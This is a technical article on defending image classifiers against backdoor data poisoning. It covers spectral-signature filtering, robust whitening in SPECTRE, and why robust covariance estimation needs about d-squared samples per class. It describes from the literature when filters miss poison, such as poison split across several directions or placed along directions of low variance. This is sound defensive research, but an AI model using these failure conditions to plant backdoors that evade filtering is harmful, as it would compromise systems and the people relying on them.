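# Robust covariance estimation for filtering poisoned training data when classes have few examples

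## Finding poisoned examples by whitening, and how many examples a class has

Robust covariance estimation is a branch of statistics that measures how data vary when someone may have tampered with some of the data. In machine learning security, it helps find training examples that an attacker has planted. The defender takes one class at a time, estimates how its clean examples vary, and removes examples that fall too far outside that pattern. The efficient methods have guarantees only when a class has roughly as many examples as the square of the number of measurements per example, and real classes are far smaller.

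In a backdoor attack, an attacker chooses a trigger, adds it to a few training examples and labels them as one class, the target class. A network trained on data that includes these poisoned examples classifies ordinary inputs correctly but assigns the target class to inputs that carry the trigger. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small sticker that makes a traffic system read a stop sign as "go". The attacker does not need many poisoned examples. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, added 250 poisoned images to a target class of 5,000. The network then assigned close to 90% of the test images with the trigger to the target class, while its accuracy on ordinary images stayed at the usual 92–93%.

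The poison fraction, ε, is the share of a class's examples that are poisoned. (Some papers divide by the number of clean examples instead, among them the 2021 paper on the defence SPECTRE. The 250 images above are 5% by that count and an ε of 4.8%.)

Inspecting images by eye does not always reveal the poisoned ones. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) made poisoned images that look like ordinary members of the target class, have the correct label and show no trigger. Defenders therefore examine each example's representation, the vector of d numbers that a hidden layer of the trained network computes from it. Training tends to amplify the trigger in the representation because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label. Tran and colleagues found a separation between clean and poisoned images in the representations that they could not find in the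 raw pixels.

### Why the top principal direction can miss the poison

The mean of a class is the average of its representations. The covariance is a d × d matrix. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and its off-diagonal entries measure how each pair of coordinates varies together. The matrix also determines the variance along any other direction. The top principal direction is the one along which the data vary most.

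Tran and colleagues built their defence on that direction. For each class they subtract the mean, find the top principal direction, and score each example by its squared coordinate along it. They remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as they expect the attacker to have planted, and retrain from scratch. The idea is that a group of examples with a shifted mean stretches the data along the line of the shift. They proved that the method works if the squared distance between the clean mean and the poisoned mean is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. There is then a threshold such that fewer than a fraction ε of the clean examples score above it and fewer than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples score below it.

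The weakness is that σ² has to be at least as large as the variance in every direction, including directions unrelated to the trigger. Photographs of deer, for example, differ in background, pose and lighting. If the representations vary strongly with these, the top principal direction reflects those differences, and the poison adds too little variance to change it.

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found that this is common. They planted a one-pixel trigger in CIFAR-10 and ran the spectral-signature defence, which removed 471 of 500 poisoned images, 103 of 250, and none of 125. In the last case it removed only clean images, and after retraining, the backdoor's success rate on triggered test images rose from 63% to 83%. An attacker can also spread the poison over several directions. When the researchers used three different pixels, one per poisoned image, and showed all three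 together at test time, the defence caught 147 of 500 poisoned images. Plots of the representations show why the defence fails. The poisoned examples lie among the clean ones along the top principal directions, and the directions that separate them are ones in which the whole class varies little.

The proposed remedy is whitening, which multiplies the centred data by the inverse square root of a covariance matrix, Σ^(-1/2). If Σ is the exact covariance of the clean examples, the whitened clean data have variance 1 in every direction. A shift that was small in absolute terms but large relative to the clean data's spread in that direction then becomes visible. The Mahalanobis distance measures distance in standard deviations of the clean data. It equals ordinary distance after exact whitening, but doesn't require transforming the data. Other detectors also use it on representations. *MahaVar*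 (2026), for example, starts from a standard method that flags unfamiliar inputs by their Mahalanobis distance from each class mean in a network's second-to-last layer. For filtering, the most important distance is the separation, which is the distance between the mean of the clean examples and the mean of the poisoned ones.

A defender does not know which examples are clean, however, and the covariance of the whole class is the wrong matrix to whiten with. Tran and colleagues give its exact form. If Δ is the difference between the two means, the covariance of the mixture is

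(1 − ε) Σ_clean + ε Σ_poison + ε(1 − ε) ΔΔᵀ.

The last term is extra variance along the line of the shift, and whitening with the mixture covariance removes it. When the poisoned examples have the same spread as the clean ones, a true separation of s shrinks to s / √(1 + ε(1 − ε)s²). At ε = 5%, the whitened separation stays below 4.6 however far the poisoned examples lie from the clean ones. Whitening also gives every direction variance 1, so a search for directions with unusual variance finds none.

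Whitening therefore requires an estimate of the clean covariance that the poison cannot distort much. SPECTRE reduces the dimension, whitens with such a robust estimate and removes the examples with the highest outlier scores. On the attack with 125 one-pixel images, Hayase and colleagues compared SPECTRE with an otherwise identical version that used the ordinary covariance. That version removed 51 of the poisoned images, while SPECTRE removed 124.

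### What the attacker may do, and two ways to measure the error

Guarantees for robust estimators assume a contamination model, which specifies what the attacker may do. In the strong contamination model, an adversary inspects n independent samples and then replaces a fraction ε of them with arbitrary points (Storozhenko, *On the SoS Certifiability of Log-Concave Distributions*, 2026). The adversary may also have unlimited computing power and know the algorithm (Novikov, *Nearly Optimal Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation Beyond Gaussians*, 2025). *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) calls the samples from the distribution of interest inliers and the rest outliers. In an older and weaker model, due to the statistician Peter Huber, the adversary adds points without having seen the samples and cannot delete any (*Being Robust (in High Dimensions)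 Can Be Practical*, 2017).

The strong model fits backdoor attacks only loosely. It assumes a more powerful attacker, since a backdoor attacker usually only adds examples, and chooses images, not representations. It also assumes that the untouched samples come from a fixed distribution, but in a backdoor attack the representations of the clean examples depend on what the attacker did, because the network that produces them was trained on the poison.

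Two measures describe how good an estimate Σ̂ of the clean covariance Σ is. Both start from the matrix

E = Σ^(-1/2) Σ̂ Σ^(-1/2) − I,

which is zero when the estimate is exact. The relative Frobenius error is the square root of the sum of the squares of all entries of E, so it adds up the errors over all pairs of directions. The relative spectral error is the largest absolute eigenvalue of E, which is the error in the worst single direction.

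A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose the true variances are 100 and 0.01 and the two directions are uncorrelated. Estimates of 110 and 0.012 are off by 10 and 0.002, but the errors relative to the truth are 0.1 and 0.2, so the smaller variance has the worse estimate. The relative spectral error is 0.2 and the relative Frobenius error is √(0.1² + 0.2²), about 0.22. Now suppose both variances are exactly right, but the estimated covariance between the two directions is 0.2 instead of 0. Dividing by the standard deviations, 10 and 0.1, leaves 0.2 in both off-diagonal entries of E. Its eigenvalues are 0.2 and −0.2, so the relative spectral error is again 0.2, but the relative Frobenius error is higher, about 0.28, because both off-diagonal entries contribute to it.

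The gap becomes large in high dimension. An error of 0.1 in each of 2,000 directions gives a relative spectral error of 0.1 and a relative Frobenius error of about 4.5. Novikov notes that the Frobenius error is always at least as large as the spectral error and can exceed it by a factor of up to √d.

The spectral error is the more direct measure for finding poison. If it is at most δ < 1, the estimated variance in every direction is between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times the true variance, so a true separation of s gives a measured separation between s/√(1 + δ) and s/√(1 − δ). With δ = 0.2, a separation of 10 would be measured as between 9.1 and 11.2. Bounding the Frobenius error is a stricter requirement. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* uses this error because rescaling or rotating the data does not change it, and because it limits the total variation distance, the largest difference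 between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The theorem that Hayase and colleagues cite for their estimator bounds the Frobenius error.

### How many examples a class has

A covariance matrix is symmetric, so in d dimensions it has d(d + 1)/2 free entries. The representations in SPECTRE have 4,096 dimensions, which is consistent with a layer that has 64 filters at each of 8 × 8 positions in the image. Their covariance has about 8.4 million free entries, but a CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 training images from which to estimate them.

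CIFAR-10 has many images per class for an image dataset. The related CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*), as does Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes (Hugging Face, *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet*). ImageNet has 732 to 1,300 training images per class. Saha and colleagues trained on 800 ImageNet images per class and added 100 poisoned ones to the target class. For a test on face recognition, Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, had 380 images of each person and kept a fifth of them for testing, which left 304 for training. They chose the 100 people with the most images out of nearly 100,000, some of whom have only two.

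The table compares these numbers with the dimension d. For AlexNet and the ResNets other than SPECTRE's, d is the standard width of the last hidden layer before the classifier. The value depends on the network and layer, so the rows for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet show one common choice. Using a ResNet-50 would raise their d to 2,048.

| Data | Clean training examples per class | Network | d | Examples per dimension | Free entries in the covariance |
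|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 32-layer ResNet, as in SPECTRE | 4,096 | 1.2 | 8.4 million |
| ImageNet | 732 to 1,300 | ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 2.1 million |
| ImageNet, two-class test | 800 | AlexNet | 4,096 | 0.2 | 8.4 million |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | ResNet-18 | 512 | 1.0 | 131,000 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 500 | ResNet-18 | 512 | 1.0 | 131,000 |
| Faces | 304 | ResNet-18 | 512 | 0.6 | 131,000 |

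Apart from the face data, these datasets have classes of equal or similar size because researchers built them that way. Real-world data are often far more uneven. Lin and colleagues mention medical datasets in which healthy cases outnumber cancers by more than 1,000 to 1. They also found that several existing defences lost most of their effectiveness when the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest, which they attribute to the defences' reliance on class-wide statistics. But they poisoned the largest class, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a small target class.

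### A running example

The methods can be compared numerically on an invented class of 500 examples in 2,000 dimensions, of which 25 are poisoned, so ε is 5%. The clean examples have variance 100 in 10 directions, variance 1 in another 90, and variance 0.01 in the remaining 1,900. The poisoned examples have the same spread around a shifted mean. In case A, the shift is 4 units along a direction with variance 1, where the standard deviation is 1, so the separation is 4. In case B, the shift is 1 unit along a direction with variance 0.01, where the standard deviation is 0.1, so the separation is 10.

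In the mixture formula, the poison adds ε(1 − ε) = 0.0475 times the squared shift to the class's variance along the direction of the shift and leaves the variance in perpendicular directions unchanged.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of the poisoned mean | 4 | 1 |
| Clean variance along the shift | 1 | 0.01 |
| Separation | 4 | 10 |
| Variance along the shift with the poison included | 1.76 | 0.0575 |
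| Rank of that direction among the 2,000 | 11th | 101st |
| The same variance after whitening with the exact clean covariance | 1.76 | 5.75 |
| Separation after whitening with the mixture covariance | 3.0 | 4.2 |

Both directions have much less variance than the top ten, which have variance 100 each. In either case, the shift would have to reach about 46 units before its direction had more variance than those ten. The spectral-signature score is therefore computed along a direction in which clean and poisoned examples have the same distribution. Removing the 37 examples with the highest scores would remove about two of the 25 poisoned examples, as many as removing 37 at random.

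Whitening with the exact clean covariance gives every direction except that of the shift a variance of 1, so the shift becomes the direction of greatest variance in both cases. Suppose the data are Gaussian and the defender puts a cut halfway between the two means. Case B then splits almost perfectly, since each mean is five standard deviations from the cut. In case A each mean is only two standard deviations away, and about 11 of the 475 clean examples land on the wrong side, along with perhaps one poisoned example. Case B splits this well even though its separation of 10 narrowly misses the condition that Tran and colleagues proved sufficient, which requires about 11 after whitening.

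But the defender does not have the exact clean covariance. The defender has to estimate its 2,001,000 free entries from the class's 500 × 2,000 = 1,000,000 numbers, 50,000 of which come from the attacker's examples.

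## How robust covariance estimation works and why it asks for about d² samples

Robust estimators use fourth powers of the data as well as squares to find poison that ordinary whitening hides. Using the fourth powers requires about d² examples.

### How ordinary whitening hides the poison

Ordinary whitening uses the covariance of the whole class, including any poison. As shown earlier, this caps the whitened separation at 4.6 when ε = 5%, because moving the poison further out inflates the estimated spread almost as fast. In case B of the running example, the whitened variance along the shift is 1, of which 0.83 comes from the gap between the groups and 0.17 from the spread within them. The groups are still ten within-group standard deviations apart, because whitening rescales the gap and the within-group spread by the same factor. But the variance is also 1 in the other 1,999 directions,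 so principal component analysis cannot single out the shift direction.

*Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) constructs a case in which filtering fails both without whitening and with ordinary whitening. (In federated learning, many clients train a shared model on their own data, and here an attacker controls some of the clients.) The clean data have variance σ² in every direction except one, where the variance is much smaller. The attacker places all the poison at a single point along that direction, which I will call the poisoned direction. Without whitening, a large enough σ² makes the top principal direction almost perpendicular to the poisoned direction. The poison then projects close to the centre of the clean data, and removing the extremes can only raise the poison fraction. Ordinary whitening gives all directions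 the same variance, so the top principal direction is effectively random. In high dimension, a random direction is also almost perpendicular to the poisoned direction, so the filter fails in the same way.

On real representations the failure is less complete. Hayase and colleagues' comparison of ordinary and robust whitening also includes a version of SPECTRE that has no whitening but is otherwise identical. They used both pixels and faint wave patterns as triggers. They also tested "label-consistent" attacks, in which the poisoned images really belong to the target class, but the attacker uses small adversarial changes or a generative network (GAN) to make them hard to classify without the trigger. The table gives the number of poisoned images that each version removed from a class with 5,000 clean ones.

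| Attack | Poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary whitening | Robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Three pixels | 500 | 153 | 336 | 490 |
| Three pixels | 125 | 0 | 37 | 123 |
| One wave pattern | 500 | 19 | 421 | 493 |
| One wave pattern | 125 | 0 | 67 | 124 |
| Two wave patterns | 500 | 457 | 407 | 493 |
| Two wave patterns | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
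| Label-consistent, adversarial | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Label-consistent, adversarial | 125 | 1 | 125 | 125 |
| Label-consistent, GAN | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Label-consistent, GAN | 125 | 79 | 124 | 125 |

Robust estimation makes a large difference for the pixel and wave attacks but almost none for the label-consistent ones, where ordinary whitening already finds nearly all the poisoned images. With 500 images and two wave patterns, ordinary whitening does worse than no whitening. Small differences mean little because the researchers trained only one network per poisoned dataset, and their full results give 122 instead of 124 for the smaller one-pixel attack.

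Ordinary whitening probably finds some of the poison because SPECTRE's score depends on an example's total length after whitening as well as on the top direction. With 125 poisoned images, ordinary whitening can leave a separation of up to 6.5, which adds noticeably to the length when the dimension is low.

### From outliers in the mean to outliers in the covariance

The covariance filter extends a simpler filter for the mean, which *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* explains as follows. Suppose 5% of the examples are outliers, and they move the average by 0.5 along some direction. They must then lie 10 units out along that direction on average, which adds at least 0.05 × 10² = 5 to a variance that should be 1. The defender can find the direction with principal component analysis, remove the examples that lie far out along it, and repeat. Any outliers that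 survive do little harm to the estimate if they point in random directions, because their effects mostly cancel.

The covariance of data centred at zero is also a mean, because it is the average of the matrices xxᵀ, whose entries are the products of pairs of coordinates. Outliers that distort this average must make some product, or some combination of products, vary too much. The variance of a product involves fourth powers of the data.

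The defender needs to know how much variation is too much. The mean filter relies on a known covariance, but the normal variation of the products depends on the covariance the defender is trying to estimate. The defender therefore assumes that the clean data are Gaussian, because a Gaussian's covariance determines all its higher moments. For example, if a coordinate has variance 1, its square has variance 2. The defender can then provisionally use the current covariance to calculate how much each combination of products would vary in Gaussian data, and compare that with the actual variation.

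### The filter step by step

The version in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* works on quadratic polynomials. If y is a whitened example and A is a symmetric d × d matrix, the polynomial is

p(y) = (yᵀAy − tr A) / √2,

where tr A is the sum of the diagonal entries. When the squares of the entries of A add up to 1, this polynomial has mean 0 and variance 1 on Gaussian data. If A picks out one direction, p measures the square of the coordinate along it. Other choices of A measure products of two coordinates, or mixtures of many squares and products.

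1. **Remove the mean.** Split the class into two halves, subtract each example in one half from its partner in the other, and divide by √2. The differences have mean zero, and those between two clean examples have the clean covariance Σ.
2. **Discard extreme distances.** Compute the covariance Σ′ of the remaining differences. Remove any difference whose squared Mahalanobis distance under Σ′ exceeds a constant times d log n, and recompute Σ′.
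3. **Find the worst polynomial.** Whiten with Σ′ and find the quadratic polynomial with the largest variance. If that variance is at most 1 + Cε log²(1/ε), where C is a constant, stop and return Σ′.
4. **Cut the tail.** Otherwise, compute the polynomial for every difference and subtract the median. Look for a threshold that more of the differences exceed than clean data could explain, remove those, and go back to step 2.

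Clean data can account for only part of the tail, so each cut brings the remaining set closer to the clean set. The algorithm then whitens the original examples with the final covariance and estimates their centre with the mean filter.

Subtracting pairs halves the number of vectors and can double the poison fraction, since one poisoned example is enough to contaminate a difference. With random pairing and ε = 5%, 9.5% of the differences combine a clean example with a poisoned one. Another 0.25% combine two poisoned examples, whose shifts cancel.

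The distance check removes only gross outliers. In 2,000 dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a clean Gaussian example from the clean mean is about 2,000, with a standard deviation of 63. Poisoned examples average 2,100 in case B and 2,016 in case A, so total distance would be a weak test even with the exact clean covariance.

The quadratic polynomials do much better, at least with unlimited data. One of them measures the squared coordinate along the shift. In case B, after whitening with Σ′, the mixed differences lie around 2.9 and −2.9 along the shift, and the rest lie around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.42. The overall variance along the shift is 1, as in every other direction, but the polynomial has a variance of 3.6, compared with 1 for Gaussian data. In case A, the polynomial's variance is 1.7.

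Repeating the process helps because each removal weakens the masking. If one pass removes half of the mixed differences in case B, the estimated variance along the shift falls from 0.0575 to about 0.035. The next whitening moves the remaining mixed differences out to about 3.8 and −3.8, where they are easier to detect.

However, the thresholds in the proof are too high for such data. They start at 10 log(1/ε), which is 23 when a tenth of the differences are contaminated, while the mixed differences in case B give the polynomial an average value of only 5.6. The filter would remove none of them. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* reports that a direct implementation also removed no outliers in many realistic settings. The researchers therefore tuned the threshold to the data, adjusting the assumed rate at which the tail falls off until the filter removed between 0.5 and 1.5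 times the expected number of outliers. This tuning greatly improved accuracy, but the theorem does not cover it.

### What the theorem promises

Theorem 3.3 of *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* assumes that the uncorrupted examples are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, and that an adversary corrupts a fraction ε of them. If the number of examples is at least of order

d²/ε², times a power of log(d/ε),

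then with probability at least 9/10 the algorithm returns an estimate whose relative Frobenius error is O(ε log(1/ε)), that is, at most a constant times ε log(1/ε). The error does not grow with the dimension.

At ε = 5%, ε log(1/ε) is 0.15, so if the constant were 1, the estimated variance in every direction would be within 15% of the truth. The original 2016 analysis of the filter required about d⁶/ε² examples, so the 2017 result was a large improvement.

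An accurate covariance estimate does not by itself guarantee that a defence finds the poison, but Wang and colleagues give conditions under which SPECTRE does. They assume that the clean and poisoned representations are both Gaussian and that the poison has less variance than the clean data in every direction. If the separation between the two distributions is at least a constant times √(log(1/ε) + ξ), where ξ < 1 bounds the poison's variance relative to that of the clean data, filtering reduces the poison fraction from ε to a constant times εᵐ. Here m can be any positive whole number, but a larger m requires a larger separation.

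This result needs about d²/ε³ examples, which at ε = 5% is 20 times as many as the covariance theorem needs. The extra factor arises because the proof also requires the sample mean and covariance of the poisoned group to be close to their true values, and that group has only εn members. The experiments in the same paper used far fewer examples, with 50 clients in each training round.

### Where the d² comes from

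The proof separates chance from the adversary. It lists conditions that make a set of clean examples "good", shows that the filter succeeds on any corrupted version of a good set, and then shows that a large enough random sample is good with high probability. There are four conditions:

- No example has a squared Mahalanobis distance much larger than d. The allowed excess is of order √d log(d/ε).
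- The sample covariance has a relative Frobenius error of O(ε).
- Every quadratic polynomial has a sample variance within a factor of 1 + O(ε) of its Gaussian value.
- No quadratic polynomial with mean 0 and variance 1 exceeds T in absolute value on more than a fraction ε/(T² log² T) of the examples, for any T above 10 log(1/ε).

Even with no attacker, the condition on the sample covariance requires about d²/ε² examples. For n Gaussian examples with variance 1 in every direction, each off-diagonal entry of the sample covariance has an expected squared error of 1/n, and each diagonal entry 2/n. These sum to d(d + 1)/n over the whole matrix, so the relative Frobenius error is about d/√n. Reducing it to ε requires n ≈ d²/ε². With 5,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, the error is about 58.

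The condition on variances also requires about d² samples. Like a covariance matrix, A has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, so the quadratic polynomials form a space with about d²/2 dimensions. The sample variance of any one polynomial converges quickly, but the filter searches for the worst polynomial, so the sample variances must be accurate for all of them at once.

The proof handles this by choosing a finite set of polynomials such that every other polynomial is close to one in the set. The set has about 2^(d²) members, up to a constant in the exponent. To keep the chance that any member fails small, each member's chance of failure must be below roughly 2^(−d²). The chance that an average over n examples is off by a proportion ε falls roughly like e^(−nε²), so n must be of order d²/ε².

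With too few samples, a single clean example can inflate a polynomial's sample variance. After whitening with the exact clean covariance, each example lies about √d from the centre. The polynomial that measures the squared coordinate along one example's direction has a value of about d/√2 at that example, which alone adds d²/(2n) to the sample variance. In 4,096 dimensions with 5,000 examples, this adds almost 1,700 to a variance that should be close to 1. In the running example it adds 4,000. Any clean example can produce such a polynomial, so a large variance no longer indicates poison. To keep this contribution well below 1, n has to be much larger than d²/2.

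The condition on tails is the hardest to prove. A direct argument needs about d³ examples, because it must control all 2^(d²) quadratic polynomials at T = d, and the tails of some fall only like e^(−T). The proof needs fewer because it splits each polynomial into about log d pieces according to the eigenvalues of A. Pieces with only a few large eigenvalues have heavy tails, but they take few numbers to describe, so there are few of them. Pieces that spread over many directions are far more numerous, but their tails fall faster. Because of this tradeoff, about d² examples are enough for every piece.

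### Mean estimation needs far fewer

If the covariance is known, the defender only has to estimate the mean, and the filter searches over directions instead of quadratic polynomials. The directions form a d-dimensional family, and about 2^d of them are enough for the proof. The number of samples required falls to about d/ε², again up to logarithmic factors, for an error of O(ε√log(1/ε)) in Euclidean distance after the data are rescaled to have variance 1 in every direction. This bound holds for any distribution whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's.

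The two results are consistent because covariance estimation is mean estimation for the matrices xxᵀ. These matrices have about d²/2 distinct entries, and replacing d with d²/2 turns d/ε² into d²/ε², up to a constant.

The next table applies both formulas to classes from the previous section, with ε = 5% and all constants and logarithms set to 1.

| Data | d | Examples in the class | Mean, known covariance (d/ε²) | Covariance (d²/ε²) |
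|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, as in SPECTRE | 4,096 | 5,000 | 1.6 million | 6.7 billion |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 732 to 1,300 | 820,000 | 1.7 billion |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 512 | 500 | 200,000 | 105 million |
| Running example | 2,000 | 500 | 800,000 | 1.6 billion |

For SPECTRE's CIFAR-10 representations, the covariance theorem requires 6.7 billion examples, more than a million times the 5,000 in the class. With the same constants, 5,000 examples would be enough for three dimensions. The proof also has a factor of log⁵(d/ε), which is about 185,000 here and would raise the requirement to more than 10¹⁵ examples.

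Small classes have too few examples even for this kind of guarantee on the mean. A weaker theorem in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* assumes only an upper bound on the variance in every direction and requires about (d/ε) log d examples for an error of order √ε times the largest standard deviation. Even without the logarithm, that is about 82,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions at ε = 0.05.

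These figures are orders of magnitude, and the filter can work with fewer examples than the formula gives. The covariance experiments in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* used artificial Gaussian data with 5% outliers in 10 to 100 dimensions, with 0.5d/ε² examples, or 200 per dimension. At d = 100 that is 20,000 examples, while d²/ε² would be 4 million. The filter's relative Frobenius error was only about 10⁻⁴ higher than that of the ordinary covariance of the clean examples. The best competing estimator's error was 0.1 to 2 higher. The researchers concluded that the constants and logarithms in the theory are often small or absent in practice.

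The result is less encouraging for small classes than it seems, because the filter was compared with the clean sample covariance, which itself has a relative Frobenius error of about 0.7 at d = 100 and n = 20,000. The filter removed nearly all the error caused by the outliers but could not reduce the error due to the limited sample. The experiment also used at least 2d² examples at every dimension. It therefore suggests that the factor 1/ε² may be pessimistic, but it does not test the filter with fewer than d² examples, and every class in the table above has fewer than that.

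For the relative Frobenius error, d²/ε² is close to the minimum for any estimator, however slow, though other error measures can be less demanding.

### Running time

The theorem guarantees only that the algorithm runs in polynomial time, and a direct implementation is slow and needs a lot of memory. To find the worst polynomial, the algorithm turns each whitened vector y into the d² products of its coordinates and builds a d² × d² matrix from them. The top eigenvector of this matrix, rearranged as a d × d matrix, is A. According to Hayase and colleagues, this takes memory of order d⁴ and time of order nd⁴. In 4,096 dimensions, the matrix would have 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries and take up more than two petabytes in standard double precision. Memory also limited the 2017 experiments to 100 dimensions.

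SPECTRE's code finds the top eigenvector without building the large matrix. Standard methods only need the product of that matrix with a few trial vectors, each of which corresponds to a d × d matrix A. To compute each product, the code calculates yᵀAy for every example, averages the matrices yyᵀ with these values as weights, and subtracts a correction for the mean. This takes time of order nd² and memory of order nd + d². For 5,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, it reduces storage to about 37 million numbers, or 300 megabytes. Hayase and colleagues report a speed-up of several orders of magnitude, and later algorithms bring the total time close to that of computing an ordinary covariance.

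The faster code still could not run on the full representations because the classes had too few examples. A CIFAR-10 class with 125 poisoned images has 5,125 examples, which pairing turns into 2,562 differences. That is too few for their covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions to have an inverse, so the filter cannot compute the Mahalanobis distances in its second step.

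## Whether fewer than d² samples can be enough

Whether fewer than d² examples are enough depends on which error the defender needs to keep small and how long the algorithm can run. A small relative Frobenius error takes about d² examples, with or without poison. A moderate relative spectral error, which is closer to what whitening needs, takes only about d examples, but at a fixed poison fraction ε, the known methods that use so few examples run in exponential time. Several kinds of evidence suggest that efficient algorithms need about ε²d² examples, though nobody has proved it.

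### Frobenius error and spectral error

For clean Gaussian data, the ordinary covariance has a relative Frobenius error of about d/√n, as the previous section showed. In 4,096 dimensions, an error of 1/2 therefore requires about 67 million examples. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, note that any method needs on the order of d² examples to make this error small, even without outliers.

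The relative spectral error is easier to control because it involves only the worst direction. For the ordinary covariance of clean Gaussian data, it is about 2√(d/n) + d/n, so a fixed number of examples per dimension is enough to reach a given error. Reaching an error of 1/2 takes about 20 examples per dimension, or about 81,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions.

Poisoning does not change this in principle. Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2024), in *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications*, credit Chen, Gao and Ren with the result that order d examples still give a constant relative spectral error when a small constant fraction are outliers. A method of this kind estimates the variance along each of a dense set of directions, using an estimator that tolerates outliers (such as one based on a median), and then looks for a matrix consistent with all the estimates.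 The probability that a given estimate is badly wrong shrinks exponentially in n, so a constant multiple of d examples is enough for all the estimates at once. But the method is impractical because the set has to contain something like 2^d directions, which for d = 4,096 is a number with more than 1,200 digits.

A constant spectral error is enough to find some poison but not all. Suppose the defender in the running example has an estimate with a relative spectral error of 1/2. After whitening with this estimate, the variance of the clean data could be anywhere between 0.67 and 2 in any given direction. In case B, the poison would still raise the variance in some direction to at least 3.8, well above that range. In case A, the variance in the poisoned direction might be only 1.2, which is within the clean range, so the poison could go unnoticed. Reliably detecting the poison in case A requires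 an error below about 0.28.

Any method, however slow, needs at least on the order of d samples. The running example has 500 examples in 2,000 dimensions, so its sample size is a quarter of d.

### Poison that leaves the covariance looking normal

Efficient algorithms have trouble with poison that does not show up in the covariance of the whole class. Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues construct an example in which the data are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction but one. In that direction, which the algorithm does not know, the clean examples have a smaller variance, 1 − α. Half of the poison is clustered around δ and half around −δ, with δ chosen so that the overall variance is exactly 1. For ε = 5% and α = 1/2, δ is about 3.1.

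The covariance of this class is the identity matrix, so ordinary whitening has no effect and principal component analysis cannot find the hidden direction. Third moments do not help either, because the contributions from the two halves of the poison cancel. However, the fourth moment along the hidden direction is 8.2, compared with 3 for Gaussian data.

An algorithm could detect this immediately if it were given the direction, but it has to search for the direction. Until n approaches d², single clean examples produce larger fourth moments in other directions by chance (see the previous section).

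According to *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2024), if the data along the hidden direction match a Gaussian in their first k − 1 moments and differ in the k-th, a simple spectral algorithm finds the direction with about d^(k/2) examples. Here k is 4, which gives about d² examples.

By the same rule, the running example should be somewhat easier. Its poison lies on only one side, which changes the third moments, so about d^1.5 examples might be enough, or about 262,000 in 4,096 dimensions. (The filter in the previous section cannot use the third moments, because it subtracts pairs of examples, which makes the data symmetric.) The lower bounds below therefore apply to an attacker who balances the poison between the two sides.

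### The evidence that efficient algorithms need more

The oldest evidence comes from the statistical-query model. An algorithm in this model can query the average of a bounded function of the data, with an error of up to τ, but has no access to individual examples. Answering one query from real data takes about 1/τ² examples. The model covers most standard techniques, including principal component analysis, moment methods and local search.

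Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart proved a lower bound for algorithms of this type that estimate the variance in every direction to within a factor of 2 when the poison fraction is about 1/log d. Such an algorithm needs either more questions than any polynomial in d, or answers so precise that a single one takes nearly d² examples. This is because a high-dimensional space has exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions in which the poison could lie, and an imprecise answer gives information about very few of them. Brute-force search also fits the model and needs only about d examples, but it takes exponentially many questions, so the theorem limits running time rather than the information in the data.

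The low-degree model covers tests that compute a polynomial of degree around log d from all the numbers in the dataset, and its bound depends on the poison fraction. Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues extended an argument by Mao and Wein to show that when ε is above about 1/√d, no such polynomial reliably detects the construction described above with far fewer than ε²d²/α⁴ examples.

The ε² appears because a smaller amount of poison has to lie further out to have the same effect on the variance. Its distance from the centre is about √(α/ε), so it changes the average fourth power by about ε × (α/ε)² = α²/ε. The number of examples needed to detect a change falls with the square of its size, so detecting this one takes about d²/(α²/ε)² = ε²d²/α⁴ examples.

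Neither model was designed for convex relaxations, which replace a hard search with an easier optimisation problem. The sum-of-squares hierarchy is a family of these relaxations, and those of higher degree are more accurate but much slower to solve. Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues proved that sum-of-squares relaxations of degree up to roughly √(log d) also fail on hidden-direction problems. These relaxations therefore cannot robustly estimate covariance to constant relative spectral error when the number of examples is d to any fixed power below 2. The same proof method also yields the earlier low-degree and statistical-query bounds. The result matters because many of the strongest robust estimators use sum-of-squares relaxations.

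### Why this is not a proof

Each result rules out one class of algorithms. A full proof that no fast algorithm can succeed with fewer than d² samples would also have to cover methods that nobody has thought of. It would imply that P differs from NP, because if the two were equal, a fast algorithm could replace the brute-force search.

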